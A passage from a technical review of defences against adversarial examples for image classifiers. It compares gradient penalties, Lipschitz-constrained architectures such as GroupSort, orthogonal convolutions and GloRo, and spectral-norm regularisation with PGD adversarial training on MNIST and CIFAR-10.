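The results table lists the 62.4% error for the network trained without the maximum penalty, although the text attributes it to the network trained with that penalty. Adding the penalty raised the error to 63.82%. The comparison with the Mądry network is therefore between two kinds of adversarial training, and the number of steps is not the main difference. By the dual-norm formula, training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 adds 0.031 times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient to the loss. In the ordinary network, the largest ℓ1 norm on the test images was about 32 times the largest ℓ2 norm, so this would be roughly equivalent to adding the ℓ2 norm. Finlay and colleagues added 0.01 times the ℓ2 norm,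 a penalty about 100 times weaker.

The ℓ2 result depends on the squashing layer. Without it, the network with the maximum penalty had an error of 100% at 1.5. Even an ordinarily trained network had an error of 87.75% with the layer, slightly lower than that of Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive network, which is hard to believe for a network trained without a defence. Gradient masking is a likely explanation, because the tanh function is almost flat for large scores and so the layer can leave PGD with gradients close to zero.

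The distances support the same conclusion. With the maximum penalty, the squashed network misclassifies half of the test images within a distance of 0.33, yet still classifies 21.6% correctly at 1.5. The Mądry network has a larger median distance, 0.58 in Rony and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy at 1.5 was only about 9% under Qian and Wegman's attack. The squashed network's higher accuracy at 1.5 may simply come from images on which PGD got stuck. Its error of 78.42% at that distance is also the best result from three architectures, and the other two had errors of 90.8% and 94.47% with the same training.

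Finlay and colleagues argue that the comparison understates their advantage, because their PGD attack was stronger than the Carlini–Wagner attack run with a standard software library's default settings. But Qian and Wegman ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for up to 10,000 iterations, so this adjustment does not seem justified.

The results at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 without the squashing layer are easier to accept because the loss is closer to linear at that distance. Even there, the average penalty, in the form of one-step adversarial training, reduced the error more than the maximum penalty did. The maximum penalty cut it from 54% to 19%, and adversarial training cut it to 13.5% with better clean accuracy. Using both lowered the error by one more percentage point.

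Finlay and Oberman (2019) provide better evidence in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. They penalised the squared ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the gradient, using finite differences to avoid the second pass of backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were about 5% more robust than the best penalised networks at distances of both 2/255 and 8/255, but took more than twice as long to train. Finlay and Oberman also ran gradient-free attacks and concluded that the penalty does not cause gradient masking. Stronger penalties increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy, as in adversarial training.

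### The Cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, penalise gradients of the scores instead of the loss. For n training images and K classes with scores f₁ to f_K, the penalty is

Ω = (1/(nK²)) Σᵢ Σₗ,ₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖₂²

The penalty Ω uses differences between scores because only these affect the prediction. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the predicted class nor the penalty, but it can change the Lipschitz constant of each score. A network cannot lower Ω by becoming more confident, because Ω contains no class probabilities.

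The penalty comes from a guarantee. Let g(x) be the lead of the predicted class over some other class. For any radius R, the other class cannot overtake it within an ℓ2 distance of

min( R, g(x) / max over ‖y − x‖₂ ≤ R of ‖∇g(y)‖₂ )

The change in the lead from x to x + δ is the sum of the slopes along the straight line between them, so it is at most ‖δ‖₂ times the steepest slope in the ball. The bound on the slope doesn't apply beyond R, so the distance cannot exceed R. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the largest distance, and the certified radius is the smallest such distance over all the other classes.

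The guarantee depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, but Ω measures the slope only at the centre. Suppose the lead is 1 at an image, stays at 1 out to a distance of 0.01, and then falls by 100 per unit of distance. The gradient at the image is zero, yet the prediction changes at 0.02. So a small gradient at the data points certifies nothing, however many points one checks. A certificate also requires a bound on how fast the gradient can change nearby, and in a ReLU network the gradient can jump. Finlay, Calder and colleagues likewise note that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the constant depends on the whole input domain.

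Gradients measured at test images also do not reliably rank networks by robustness. In Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi's experiments, the largest loss gradient on the test set was 8.3 for the squashed network with the maximum penalty and 32.1 for the unsquashed network with one-step adversarial training. The network with the smaller gradient nevertheless had the higher error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, 19.6% against 13.5%.

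Hein and Andriushchenko could compute their guarantee only for networks with one hidden layer, where they bound the slope of each hidden unit over the ball. The computation required grows quickly with depth. Certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant were on average only 13% to 69% as large as those from their local bound, depending on the dataset and the training method.

One experiment compared the Cross-Lipschitz penalty with weight decay and dropout on networks of 1,024 hidden units. Each version was trained separately on plain images, on images with random alterations such as rotations and crops, and with adversarial examples in half of every batch. On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radius and the size of the perturbation an attack needed to succeed, with similar or lower test error. For one image of a 1, the attack needed a perturbation of length 2.6, compared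 with 1.2 under weight decay and 1.1 under dropout. Adversarial training also increased both the certified radius and the perturbation needed.

On CIFAR-10 with altered images, the penalty did well on test error and attack distance, but the guarantees were "not necessarily stronger". Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that the network was too simple for the dataset. The results were similar on MNIST with a kernel classifier, which scores an image by its similarity to the training images. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a larger average attack distance than the standard regulariser (3.12 compared with 1.91) but a smaller average guarantee (0.045 compared with 0.058). They attribute the weak kernel guarantees to a loose bound, so the true safe distance may not have fallen.

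They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The penalty made the attack distance two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but it slightly reduced test accuracy and made training ten times slower.

The attack distances are probably too large throughout. The attack linearises the scores at the clean image and searches for the boundary along the resulting path, without recomputing the gradient as PGD does. Penalising the gradient at the clean image may therefore weaken this attack more than others. The experiments also don't show whether the penalty works better than adversarial training, because Hein and Andriushchenko used adversarial training as an addition to each regulariser rather than as an alternative to it.

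### Comparisons among the penalties

Guo and colleagues compared four penalties in the two-class case. Three are multiples of ν², the squared slope of the score difference, and differ in how much they depend on confidence.

| Penalty | Formula | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared input gradient | (1 − p)²ν² | 0.16ν² | 0.0001ν² |
| Curvature (norm of the Hessian) | p(1 − p)ν² | 0.24ν² | 0.0099ν² |
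| Cross-Lipschitz | ν²/2 | 0.5ν² | 0.5ν² |

For a confident prediction, the input-gradient penalty is almost zero, while the curvature penalty is about a hundred times larger. The fourth penalty, the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, is at least ν²/2. Guo and colleagues proved that this penalty has the same minimisers as the Cross-Lipschitz penalty when only the last layer is trainable.

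They then fine-tuned two small networks to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly linearises the scores to find a nearby boundary. Averaged over ten runs, the Jacobian and Cross-Lipschitz penalties gave almost the same robustness, and they also performed similarly on all ten digits and on CIFAR-10.

The curvature penalty gave the best results on the two-digit task, provided its weight was large enough. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how it treats confident predictions. The factor p(1 − p) falls fastest as p approaches 1, so training with it favours a larger lead for the correct class as well as a smaller gradient. They left the penalty out of the ten-digit comparison because it seems to require approximations with more than two classes, so they showed its advantage only on a very easy task.

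### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

The dual-norm formula links a gradient penalty to an attack of one step. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extended the link to attacks of many steps. The (p, q) operator norm of the scores' Jacobian J_f(x) is

‖J_f(x)‖ₚ,q = max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖J_f(x)v‖_q

This is the largest change in the scores, in the ℓq norm, per unit of perturbation in the ℓp norm. For p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm. They proved that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising this quantity at the training images under three conditions:

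1. The whole perturbation ball lies in one region where the network is linear.
2. The attack's step size tends to infinity, with a projection back to the ball after each step.
3. The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the scores of the clean and the perturbed image, where p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

In a linear region, a perturbation δ changes the scores by exactly J_f(x)δ. The largest change within the budget is therefore ε times the operator norm, so an attack that finds it also computes the penalty. In the ℓ2 case, each attack step multiplies the perturbation by J_f(x) on the forward pass and by its transpose on the backward pass. With an infinite step size, the projection keeps only the new direction, so repeating the step is equivalent to the power method.

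Standard adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. Mądry and colleagues use cross-entropy and small steps, and their ball usually contains many linear regions. The theorem's training loss also adds the attack term to a clean loss, so it is closer to TRADES. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately wherever the Jacobian is nearly constant across the ball.

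They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a 28-layer wide residual network. They penalised the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image and set the penalty's weight so that clean accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network. Under ten-step PGD, the penalised and adversarially trained networks were equally robust across a range of perturbation budgets, and using more steps did not change the conclusions. Both were also close to linear out to the training budget, much closer than an ordinary network was. That budget was the smallest at which the attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, so the experiment gives little evidence about larger distances, where the linear approximation would be worse.

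This approach saves no computation over PGD training, because each power iteration needs its own forward and backward pass. Roth and colleagues argue that the extra passes are necessary because a single input gradient starts from one direction in the space of scores, determined by the loss, and the network generally stretches perturbations more in another direction. In their view, this is why plain gradient penalties and FGSM training do not protect well enough against iterative attacks.

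Roth and colleagues also trained networks with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the spectral norm of every weight matrix. At the same clean accuracy, it gave little robustness and hardly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian at test images. Computing the spectral norms more precisely, with ten power iterations per update instead of one, made no difference. This result concerns a soft penalty weak enough to preserve clean accuracy. Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive networks did gain robustness from strict limits on the weights, but their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 79%.

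## Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound compared with PGD training

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The first networks that kept this product small had poor accuracy, partly because they used ReLU activations. A ReLU network can compute some simple functions only if the product is larger than the function's own Lipschitz constant. Later designs changed the activation function, the convolutions and the loss, and raised both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD-trained networks still withstand attacks better, but their robustness is not certified.

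### What ReLU networks cannot compute

A small Lipschitz constant does not in itself rule out accurate classification. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed that if every image in one class is more than a distance c from every image in another, a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify all these images correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than c/2. In the ℓ∞ norm, 95% of MNIST images are at least 0.98 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 away. A function of this kind could therefore be robust on those images to perturbations of up to 0.49 for MNIST and 0.196 (about 50/255) for CIFAR-10. It would probably classify new images badly, as Huster and colleagues acknowledge, because it relies on distances to stored examples.

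The difficulty lies in the layer product. In the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer has the weights 1 and −1 in separate rows, so its constant is 1. The second layer has both weights in one row, so its constant is 2. The product is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

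Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can do better. They define a function's intrinsic variability as the sum of the sizes of the changes in its slope along a line, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends.

1. A straight line of slope 1 has an intrinsic variability of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
2. A weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their variabilities, using absolute weights. A layer with constant c therefore raises the largest variability among its units by a factor of at most c.
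3. A ReLU never raises it.
4. A network with layer product k therefore has a variability of at most 2k along any line whose direction has ℓ∞ length 1.

The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, which gives a variability of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag of slope ±1 with n corners has a variability of 2n + 2, so its layer product must be at least n + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1. A certificate based on the product therefore covers at most 1/(n + 1) of the distance that the true constant would guarantee.

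Huster and colleagues extend this limit to the ℓ2 norm using an inequality between matrix norms that does not hold in general, but Anil and colleagues later proved an ℓ2 version separately.

On MNIST, Huster and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 500 hidden units and penalised the product of its two layers' Lipschitz constants. Stronger penalties at first enlarged the certified radii, then stopped helping, while clean accuracy fell. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. Extra layers helped only slightly in the ℓ2 norm, and deeper networks were hard to train in the ℓ∞ norm. A tighter bound from earlier work, which treats two layers together, gave better certificates. It also gives the correct constant of 1 for the absolute-value network described above.

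### Sorting activations and gradient-norm preservation

Anil and colleagues explain the same weakness through the gradient. In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, no layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards, so the network can represent a function whose gradient has length 1 everywhere only if every layer preserves that length. A ReLU sets the gradient to zero for every unit with a negative input, so it preserves the length only if all the units that affect the output are active, and then the network is linear. They prove that the same holds for any monotonic activation that acts on each unit separately. If the weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear and therefore cannot represent |x|.

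The conflict also appears in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with a Lipschitz bound of 10, but the steepest slope they observed was closer to 8. When they tightened the bound, more units were active on every training image and so added no nonlinearity. In the worst case, this happened to about 10% of units.

Their replacement, GroupSort, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the entries of the gradient, so its length stays the same in every norm. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. It computes the absolute value with a layer product of 1:

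x → (x, −x) → (|x|, −|x|) → |x|

The first layer is the same as before. MaxMin puts |x| first, and the last layer selects it with weights 1 and 0.

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks with ℓ∞-constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. The central step is to run two such networks in parallel and apply a final MaxMin to get the maximum or minimum of their outputs, which shows that the class is closed under both operations. The networks can also match any two values that the Lipschitz bound permits at any two points, so the result follows from a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The proof does not cover weights with a spectral-norm limit, the usual choice for ℓ2 certificates. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate all such functions with ordinary ReLUs instead of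 MaxMin.

In a synthetic test, the choice of activation made a large difference to networks with spectral-norm limits. Anil and colleagues trained seven-layer networks to approximate a cone of slope 1 in 512 dimensions, where a perfect approximation scores 1. ReLU networks scored 0.49, MaxMin networks scored 0.88, and networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00.

For ℓ2 bounds, Anil and colleagues make the weight matrices orthonormal, because a matrix with small singular values shrinks the gradient. Parseval training takes one small step towards orthonormality after each update, whereas they run two or three full Björck steps in every forward pass and at least 15 at the end of training, so the final bound is tight.

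### The ℓ∞ comparison on MNIST

Anil and colleagues compared networks of this kind with PGD training on MNIST. They limited the row sums of the weights so that the whole network had an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of K = 1,000, and trained it on clean images with the hinge loss

Σ over i ≠ t of max(0, Ka − (fₜ(x) − fᵢ(x)))

Here t is the correct class and a is 0.1 or 0.3. The loss is zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least Ka. The value 1,000 only sets the scale of the scores.

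They attacked every network with FGSM and with 200-step PGD from random restarts, using a loss based on the difference between class scores, and plotted accuracy against the ℓ∞ budget. The MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and greater robustness than ReLU networks with the same Lipschitz constraint. At large budgets, the margin-trained networks were more accurate than the PGD-trained one.

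This result is weak evidence about PGD training in general, because the shared architecture was too small for it. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a larger convolutional network to do better. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks had also failed under PGD training, while their larger one kept 88% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

The guaranteed radius is also smaller than the paper implies. The ℓ∞ certificate M/(2L), with L = K, guarantees the prediction within a budget ε if the margin M exceeds 2Kε. Anil and colleagues give this threshold as Kε/2, which is four times too small. For example, a one-pixel classifier with the scores Kx and −Kx has a margin of 0.2K at x = 0.1. Their threshold would guarantee a radius of 0.4, but lowering x by just over 0.1 makes it negative and changes the prediction.

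An image that just reaches the target margin therefore has a guaranteed radius of 0.15 when a = 0.3 and 0.05 when a = 0.1. Anil and colleagues describe a threshold of Kε for their plot of guaranteed accuracy, but with that threshold each point on the curve is a valid lower bound only at half the plotted budget. Accuracy at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is thus an empirical result for nearly all images, as it is for a PGD-trained network.

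### Limits in the ℓ∞ norm

The ReLU's limit matters for images because it applies to functions of as few as two pixels. The function max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, but a ReLU network needs a layer product of at least 2 to compute it. This follows from Huster and colleagues' theorem, because the function equals |t| along the line x₁ = t, x₂ = −t.

Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved broader limits for ℓ∞ networks built from norm-bounded linear layers and activations that act on each unit separately. They argue that sorting networks escape these limits because they can compute order statistics, such as the maximum or the median. Another way out is the ℓ∞-distance network, which replaces the weighted sum in each unit with a distance:

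u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

A unit's output u changes by at most ‖δ‖∞ when x changes by δ, whatever w and b are, because of the triangle inequality. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz without any constraint on its weights. A single unit with w = 0 and b = 0 computes |x| for one input, or max(x₁, x₂) for two non-negative pixels.

Many other Lipschitz networks use the ℓ2 norm. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) give one reason, which is that they found the layer-product bound loose in the ℓ∞ norm.

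### Orthogonal convolutions

Parseval networks allow for the overlapping patches of a convolution by dividing by a factor that can be too large. Li and colleagues instead build convolutions that are exactly orthogonal, starting from a block that combines two neighbouring pixels:

yᵢ = P xᵢ + (I − P) xᵢ₊₁

Here xᵢ is the vector of channel values at pixel i. The matrix P projects it onto some directions in channel space, and I − P projects onto the remaining ones. The two terms are perpendicular, so ‖yᵢ‖² is the sum of their squared lengths. Over a row of pixels that wraps around at the edge, these squares add up to Σ‖xᵢ‖², so the block preserves total length. A k × k kernel combines k − 1 such blocks in each direction with one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels.

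These kernels are difficult to train because the number of directions that P keeps is a whole number, which gradient descent cannot change gradually. Li and colleagues fix this number at half the number of channels and prove that a layer with twice as many channels can then reproduce every convolution that their construction allows at the original width.

The networks also omit some standard components. Li and colleagues leave out batch normalisation and residual connections, use the MaxMin activation function, and wrap images around at the edges instead of padding them with zeros. They reduce resolution by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which discards no information. LipNeXt, a 2026 design that Brau and colleagues describe, avoids orthogonal kernels by shifting channels between pixels.

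When Li and colleagues made the convolutions of a large CIFAR-10 network exactly orthogonal, instead of only dividing each one by its largest singular value, clean accuracy rose from 67.51% to 72.16% and certified accuracy from 53.64% to 58.26%. After training with the simpler method, many of the other singular values in the layer they examined were nearly zero, so that layer nearly erased differences between its inputs in many directions.

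### Globally robust networks

Leino and colleagues leave the layers unconstrained and put the Lipschitz bound into the classification task. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra class, written ⊥, which means that the network cannot certify its prediction. If j is the predicted class, the score of ⊥ is

s⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( sᵢ + ε · Kᵢⱼ )

where Kᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how fast the lead of class j over class i can change. This is the highest score that any rival could effectively reach within the budget. If sⱼ is higher still, no perturbation of length ε can change the prediction.

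GloRo trains with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including ⊥, which is never the correct label. The loss is therefore high for wrong predictions and for correct ones that the network cannot certify. Since Kᵢⱼ is computed from the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss by lowering the layers' spectral norms as well as by raising margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues had instead raised the score of every wrong class, which also penalises classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image.

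A variant of the loss follows TRADES but replaces the PGD search with the ⊥ class. PGD underestimates the robust error, whereas the ⊥ class overestimates it because some images that fail the certificate are robust.

The method takes fairly little computation. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training, and certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Leino and colleagues estimate the spectral norms with a few steps of the power method during training, then run it to convergence afterwards. The certificates depend on a correct implementation, and Brau and colleagues report that researchers later found exploitable errors in the original implementation.

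### The gap between PGD and certified accuracy

The table gives results at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10. The figures for the ordinary and GloRo networks come from Leino and colleagues, and the rest come from Li and colleagues. The fully connected networks follow Anil and colleagues' ℓ2 design. The nonexpansive networks are Qian and Wegman's, in the versions without adversarial training.

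| Network | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, nonexpansive | 98.65% | 86.86% | 42.13% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.71% | 81.96% | 54.46% |
| MNIST, orthogonal convolutions | 98.69% | 86.38% | 56.37% |
| MNIST, GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, nonexpansive | 79.15% | 72.07% | 44.46% |
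| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 62.60% | 50.05% | 49.97% |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonal convolutions | 72.16% | 64.12% | 58.26% |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. They differ by less than 0.1 points for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, so its true robust accuracy is almost exactly 50%. The gap is probably this small because of gradient-norm preservation. If every layer preserves the gradient's length, the difference between two class scores has a slope of exactly √2, the steepest the certificate allows. The gradient's direction may hardly change over a distance as short as 0.14, so an attack that follows the gradient reaches the decision boundary about where the certificate ends.

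Li and colleagues point out that a layer with more outputs than inputs cannot preserve every gradient. The fully connected network narrows from 3,072 inputs to 1,024 units, but the large convolutional network widens from 3 channels to 32 in its first layer, which is consistent with its larger gap of 5.9 points.

On CIFAR-10, GloRo's certified accuracy is 10.8 points below its accuracy under PGD. Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of 15.8 on the global Lipschitz constant, while the steepest slope they could find anywhere was 11.0. Using 11.0 in the certificate would raise certified accuracy to about 64%. The true constant cannot be lower than 11.0, so a better global bound could close only about half of the gap. The rest comes from the difference between global and local slopes, or from PGD missing adversarial examples. The steepest slopes Leino and colleagues found near the test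 images averaged only 3.7.

On MNIST the gaps are 19 to 45 points. The budget is eleven times as large, so the gradient can change direction more within it, and a certificate based on the steepest possible fall over the whole distance becomes pessimistic. PGD also seems to have been too weak at this distance. It left Leino and colleagues' ordinary network with 45.4% accuracy at 1.58, whereas Schott and colleagues' collection of attacks reduced another ordinary network to 8% at 1.5. Some of the MNIST figures under PGD are therefore probably well above the true robust accuracy.

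Rony and colleagues' networks, adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks, allow a rough comparison. On MNIST, the orthogonal network has 86% accuracy under attack, close to their network's roughly 85%. On CIFAR-10, GloRo has 69.2%, only slightly more than their network's 67.6%, even though it was tested with a perturbation budget less than a third as large. GloRo's clean accuracy is also 12 points lower.

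### Trading clean accuracy for margin

The loss determines how much clean accuracy a Lipschitz network gives up for larger certified radii. Chiron and colleagues start from a loss with two adjustable numbers, an offset ξ and a temperature τ:

CE( softmax( (z − ξe)/τ ), y )

Here z is the vector of scores, y is the correct class, and e is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The offset lowers the correct class's score, so that class gets the highest probability in the loss only if its original score exceeds every other score by more than ξ. Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as dividing the Lipschitz constant L by τ, so Chiron and colleagues drop τ and vary L.

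Rescaling the scores changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii. Networks with L = 1 and L = 32 can therefore have exactly the same decision boundaries, and they end up different because the loss gives images different weights. With two classes and a margin M, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of

1 / (1 + e^(M − ξ))

An image with a certified radius of 0.3 has a margin of M = 0.3 × √2 × L. With no offset, its strength at L = 1 is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for an image on the decision boundary. Training then weights nearly all images equally, and the network will misclassify some hard ones if this enlarges the margins of many easy ones. At L = 32 the strength is about one in a million, so training concentrates on images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. This improves clean accuracy but leaves the other images with small radii. A positive offset ξ moves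 the point at which the strength is 0.50 from the decision boundary to a certified radius of ξ/(L√2).

LiST, the method Chiron and colleagues propose, chooses L during training. After each epoch, it compares the network's predicted probabilities with its accuracy on held-out images, then lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10 without an offset, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. This leaves ξ as the main control over the trade-off.

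They also trained a PGD baseline and attacked all the networks with AutoAttack, which makes this a more direct comparison. The baseline is a standard 18-layer residual network, and the Lipschitz networks use an adapted version of it. Both budgets in the table use the ℓ2 norm.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 86.99% | 61.88% | – |
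| Lipschitz, L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| Lipschitz, L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

At nearly equal clean accuracy, the PGD-trained network had 61.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 19 points more than LiST without an offset. Raising the offset to 3 halved this gap but lowered LiST's clean accuracy by almost ten points. With this offset, however, LiST is provably robust on 63.06% of the test images at a perturbation budget of 0.14. The PGD-trained network probably classifies more images than that correctly at 0.14, since its accuracy under attack was almost as high at a budget more than three times as large, but it has no certificate to prove this.

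## Adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation in the same model

Earlier experiments that combined the two defences gave mixed results. Adding adversarial training to Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive CIFAR-10 network doubled its accuracy under attack, but adding the Parseval orthogonality penalty to FGSM-trained networks raised accuracy by less than a percentage point at the largest perturbation budget. Later experiments test whether adding a Lipschitz penalty improves adversarial training. The usual argument that it should is that adversarially trained networks overfit.

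### The gap between training and test robustness

In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with 15-step PGD in the ℓ2 norm. The network classified 99% of the attacked training images correctly, but only 50% of the attacked test images. They then repeated the training, capping every layer's spectral norm at β with Gouk and colleagues' rescaling rule.

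They tried four to six values of β and chose among them using 500 held-out images. The table gives accuracy under the kind of PGD attack used in training.

| CIFAR-10 network and norm | Training images | Test images | Training, with cap | Test, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ℓ2 | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| AlexNet, ℓ∞ | 99% | 44% | 86% | 54% |
| Inception, ℓ2 | 99% | 53% | 100% | 58% |
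| Inception, ℓ∞ | 98% | 48% | 62% | 56% |
| Residual, ℓ2 | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Residual, ℓ∞ | 98% | 44% | 72% | 53% |

The cap raised test accuracy under attack by 5 to 12 points. The gap between training and test accuracy is a less useful measure of success. For the Inception network (another convolutional design) in the ℓ∞ norm, the gap shrank by 44 points, from 50 to 6, but 36 of those points came from lower accuracy on the training images. On MNIST, where the gap was already small, the cap made little difference to most PGD-trained networks.

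Farnia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the cap. Their generalisation bound limits how far test error can exceed training error, and it grows with the product P of the layers' spectral norms. The proof changes the weights slightly and tracks how far the scores move. Under a one-step ℓ2 attack they also move for a second reason: the attack follows the loss gradient, and the gradient depends on the weights. This multiplies P by

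1 + (ε/κ) · P · Σᵢ (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wᵢ‖)

where κ is the shortest length that the loss gradient can have. In a five-layer network whose norms are all 1, the term added to 1 is 5ε/κ. If the norms are all 2, it is 1,984ε/κ. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks, although the two kinds behaved similarly in the experiments.

The networks in the table had no other regularisation, which makes them easy to improve on. In a separate comparison on AlexNet, accuracy on attacked validation images was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the spectral cap. Weight decay therefore gave more than half of the spectral cap's gain, even though Farnia and colleagues tried only one strength of weight decay and tuned β for the spectral cap.

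The cap also has to apply to the convolution itself. With the norm of the flattened kernel capped at 1.6 instead, the two convolutions had actual norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy fell from 60% to 55%.

### Bounding a convolution with Toeplitz matrices

The power method gives the norm of a convolution but needs repeated passes through the layer. In *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) replace this method with a formula that uses only the kernel.

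In one dimension, a convolution multiplies a row of pixels by a matrix whose entries are constant along each diagonal. This is a Toeplitz matrix. If the kernel weights are aₕ, define

f(ω) = Σₕ aₕ e^(ihω)

On an endless row of pixels, the convolution multiplies a wave of frequency ω by f(ω), so it cannot stretch any signal by more than the largest value of |f(ω)|. The same bound holds for a real image, which has edges, because the convolution's matrix is then a block of the endless one, and a block's spectral norm cannot exceed that of the whole matrix. For example, the kernel (1, 2, 1) gives f(ω) = 2 + 2 cos ω when centred, so the bound is 4. On a row of 32 pixels, the exact norm is 3.991.

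Images need two frequencies, ω₁ and ω₂, and each pair of an output channel i and an input channel j has its own function fᵢⱼ. The full bound is

LipBound = √( Σᵢ max over ω₁, ω₂ of Σⱼ |fᵢⱼ(ω₁, ω₂)|² )

Araujo and colleagues find each maximum by trying a grid of ten values for each frequency. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021), Araujo timed the method on 17 standard networks and found it 4 to 12 times faster than ten iterations of the power method.

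The formula is nearly exact for a single output channel, which is the case they tested. With several output channels it can be loose, because it adds up the channels' separate worst cases. For example, a layer that copies 64 channels unchanged has a norm of 1, but the formula gives a bound of √64 = 8. For any 3 × 3 kernel, the bound lies between one and three times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, because that sum is the average of Σ|fᵢⱼ|² over all frequencies and no |fᵢⱼ|² can exceed nine times its own average. The bound therefore follows the overall size of the weights more closely than it follows the largest singular value.

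### The combined loss and the CIFAR-10 results

Araujo and colleagues add the bound to the loss of PGD training:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ) + λ₁ Σ ‖θᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σ log LipBound(θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the weights of layer i, and the middle term is a form of weight decay. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the layers' bounds, so halving a layer's bound lowers the penalty by the same amount whichever layer it is. The penalty also includes the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking a convolution's weights without changing the network's outputs, because batch normalisation would scale the convolution's outputs back up. The penalty leaves out the last layer, so it does not bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

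The networks were wide residual networks with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, trained for 200 epochs using ten PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The value λ₂ = 0.008 was chosen from ten candidates. The ℓ∞ test was PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts, and the ℓ2 test was a Carlini–Wagner attack with 200 iterations and a fixed budget. One network used the power method instead of the Toeplitz bound.

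| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.4% | 42.6% | 47.7% | 33.4% |
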